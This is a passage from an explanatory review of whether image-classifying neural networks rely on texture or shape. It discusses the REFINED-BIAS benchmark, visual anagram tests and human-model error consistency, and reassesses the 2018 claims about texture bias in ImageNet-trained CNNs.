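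This gives another possible reason for the human shape bias of 96%. People may have named the shape partly because they could not make out the texture. In 2018, people recognised nearly all the texture pictures when they saw them alone, so the mixing probably made many of the textures hard to recognise.

The new benchmark, REFINED-BIAS, shows shape and texture in separate images. It has ten classes with a distinctive shape, such as hourglasses and iPods, and ten with a distinctive texture, such as strawberries, cheetahs and brain coral. For a shape image, the researchers isolate the object, blur its interior and draw the remaining contours in white on black. For a texture image, they cut patches from inside the object and rearrange them so no outline is left. People named 99% of the new shapes and 87% of the new textures, and kappa for texture rose to 0.80.

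The new score addresses a weakness of the old ratio, which shows only the balance between the cues. Naming 8% of the shapes and 2% of the textures gives the same shape bias as naming 80% and 20%. Kim and colleagues therefore report how well a model recognises each cue before comparing the two. If rᵢ is the position of the correct class for image i when the model's 1,000 labels are sorted from most to least likely, its sensitivity to a cue is

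sensitivity = (1/N) Σᵢ 1/rᵢ

where N is the number of images. A correct top answer counts 1, a second place counts 1/2 and a hundredth place 1/100. With S for shape sensitivity and T for texture sensitivity, texture preference is T / (S + T). The table compares this with the old texture preference, which is simply 100% minus shape bias.

| Network | Shape sensitivity | Texture sensitivity | New texture preference | Old texture preference |
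|---|---|---|---|---|
| BagNet-9 | 0.05 | 0.72 | 0.93 | 0.94 |
| BagNet-33 | 0.24 | 0.80 | 0.77 | 0.94 |
| VGG-16 | 0.55 | 0.67 | 0.55 | 0.89 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.50 | 0.78 |
| ResNet-152 | 0.64 | 0.52 | 0.45 | 0.71 |

The paper's main text reports a texture preference of 0.49 for ResNet-50, down from 0.77 on the old images, though the sensitivities in its appendix imply 0.50. Kim and colleagues see this result as agreeing with Burgert and colleagues' conclusion that ResNet-50 doesn't rely strongly on texture.

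The test does not fully support that reading. The shape and texture images come from different classes, and no picture sets one cue against the other, so 0.50 means that ResNet-50 recognises these contours about as well as these patches. The score does not show which cue the network would follow if the two conflicted, and easier textures would have raised it. Both tests also rank VGG-16, ResNet-50 and ResNet-152 in the same order, with the BagNets above them, so for these networks the new benchmark mostly changes which score counts as neutral.

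The sensitivities are more informative than the ratio. BagNet-9 scores close to zero on contours, as expected, because it sees only tiny patches. One network with strong adversarial training has a shape bias of 74% on the old images, but its shape sensitivity is 0.43, lower than the ordinary ResNet-50's 0.56. Its high shape bias evidently doesn't come from recognising contours better.

Kim and colleagues also argue that the suppression method of Burgert and colleagues doesn't fully account for low-level texture cues and still depends on ratios. They tested the method on ResNet-50s whose training should encourage the use of shape, including training on stylized images. It didn't show the expected shift towards shape, but REFINED-BIAS did. This is a good reason to prefer REFINED-BIAS only if the training actually makes networks use shape more, and the results on visual anagrams cast doubt on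 that, at least for global shape.

### Visual anagrams

Doshi and colleagues built pairs of pictures from the same 16 square pieces, arranged differently in each picture. In one pair, for example, the pieces form a wolf in one picture and an elephant in the other. The researchers made the pairs with an image generator that turns noise into a picture step by step.

1. They choose two animals and a fixed way of rearranging the 16 squares.
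2. At each step, the generator works out how to make the picture look more like a wolf, and how to make the rearranged picture look more like an elephant.
3. The software combines the two changes and applies them, so both animals emerge from the same pieces.

The 72 pairs of pictures cover nine kinds of animal. A model scores a point only if it classifies both pictures in a pair correctly, which random guessing would achieve about 1% of the time. Relying less on texture raises a model's shape bias but can't by itself raise this score.

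| Model | Pairs correct | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| BagNet-33 | 5.5% | 61.3% |
| ResNet-50 | 16.7% | – |
| Vision transformer, trained with labels | 23.6% | 76.4% |
| DINOv2, base size | 61.1% | 84.1% |
| SigLIP, base size | 77.8% | 75.0% |

The supervised transformer and SigLIP are about equally accurate on ImageNet, but SigLIP, which learned from captions, solved more than three times as many pairs. DINOv2, an encoder trained without labels or captions, also did well. The highest-scoring models approached the human score. BagNets did little better than chance, so features along the borders between pieces are not enough to solve the pairs. Preventing each patch in DINOv2 from exchanging information with distant patches sharply lowered its score, with the largest drop when this was done in the middle layers.

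Doshi and colleagues also tested networks trained on stylized images or with adversarial training. These had a much higher shape bias than ordinary networks but solved few or no additional pairs. Such training doesn't seem to teach a network how the parts of an object fit together.

The anagrams measure global shape more directly than cue-conflict images do, but they don't isolate it completely. Every picture is a rendition, because the generator was instructed to produce paintings in black on a grey background. SigLIP's lead may come partly from familiarity with this style, since it learned from web images, which include many paintings, while ImageNet has very few. Scoring by pairs also magnifies ordinary recognition errors. If errors are independent, a network that names 41% of the individual pictures correctly would solve only 17% of the pairs, about the same as ResNet-50. ResNet-50's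 score therefore shows that it performs poorly on these paintings, but not that it ignores arrangement altogether.

### Whether models make the same mistakes as people

If a model used the same cues as people, it should also tend to fail on the same images. Accuracy alone can't show this, so researchers use error consistency, which corrects for agreement by chance. If two observers are each right on 90% of images, they will agree that an image is easy or hard, in the sense of both being right or both wrong, on 82% of images by chance. With c for the agreement observed and e for the agreement expected, error consistency is

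κ = (c − e) / (1 − e)

If the two observers actually agree on 91% of images, κ is (0.91 − 0.82) / 0.18, or 0.5.

In the 2021 comparison of 52 models, the best models matched or beat people's accuracy on most of the 17 sets of altered images, but they failed on different images than people did. Most models made similar errors to each other, even when their training had little in common. Models trained on larger datasets often made errors closer to human ones.

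Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026), in *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, compared the human results from that study with the errors of their own selection of models. They first sorted the distortions into four levels of difficulty, from almost normal to unrecognisable, by how far each one lowered human accuracy. They left out the hardest level, where people were only guessing.

Models trained on images and text made the most human-like errors overall, but no model's errors matched people's as closely as people's matched each other's. On moderately difficult images, convolutional networks made more human-like errors than vision transformers, although the transformers were often more accurate on easy images. On very difficult images the order reversed, and the convolutional networks' agreement with people fell almost to zero under strong blur and noise. Xu and colleagues suggest that transformers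 depend less on fine texture, so they can still use the coarse information that remains. This would fit the texture hypothesis, but the models also differ in their training, and the study doesn't separate the effects of training and architecture.

The results show that models and people use different information. But most of these distortions are corruptions rather than changes of surface, so the results are weaker evidence about whether the difference would appear on embroideries and cartoons.

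### The 2018 claims after the new tests

Later tests support the claim that ordinary ImageNet-trained networks prefer texture on cue-conflict images. Kim and colleagues, who criticise the test, still measured a texture preference of 78% for ResNet-50. They objected that limiting the answers to 16 categories distorts a network's predictions, but the preference rose to about 82% when they allowed all 1,000 labels, so the limit had not created it. The background texture did inflate the preference, and newer models often don't show it.

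The broader claim that these networks use local features more than global shape has also held up fairly well. Fine shuffling hurts a standard ResNet-50 far more than coarse shuffling does, and the network solves few anagrams. But "texture" is too narrow a name for these features. Tests by Burgert and colleagues and by Kim and colleagues both show that ResNet-50 makes considerable use of contours, many of them probably small. The 2018 images could not separate those contours from texture, and defenders of the experiment have no good answer to that objection.

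It is still unclear whether networks rely too heavily on texture to recognise ordinary photographs. Defenders of this claim can cite the unequal severity of the alterations Burgert and colleagues used, and the opposite result that Jiang and colleagues obtained after trying to correct for it. Against the claim, a standard ResNet-50 keeps about 80% of its accuracy when a filter removes roughly half of the texture. A clearer test would strengthen the texture filter until it reduced people's accuracy as much as the shuffling does, without weakening the contours. The retraining experiments had already removed much of the support for a separate claim, that a stronger shape bias makes networks more robust.

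Defenders can also say that part of the criticism does not apply to the 2018 study. Burgert and colleagues reject the idea that convolutional networks are inherently biased towards texture, but the 2018 study had itself reversed a ResNet-50's preference for texture by changing only the training images. Its title also limits the claim to "ImageNet-trained CNNs".
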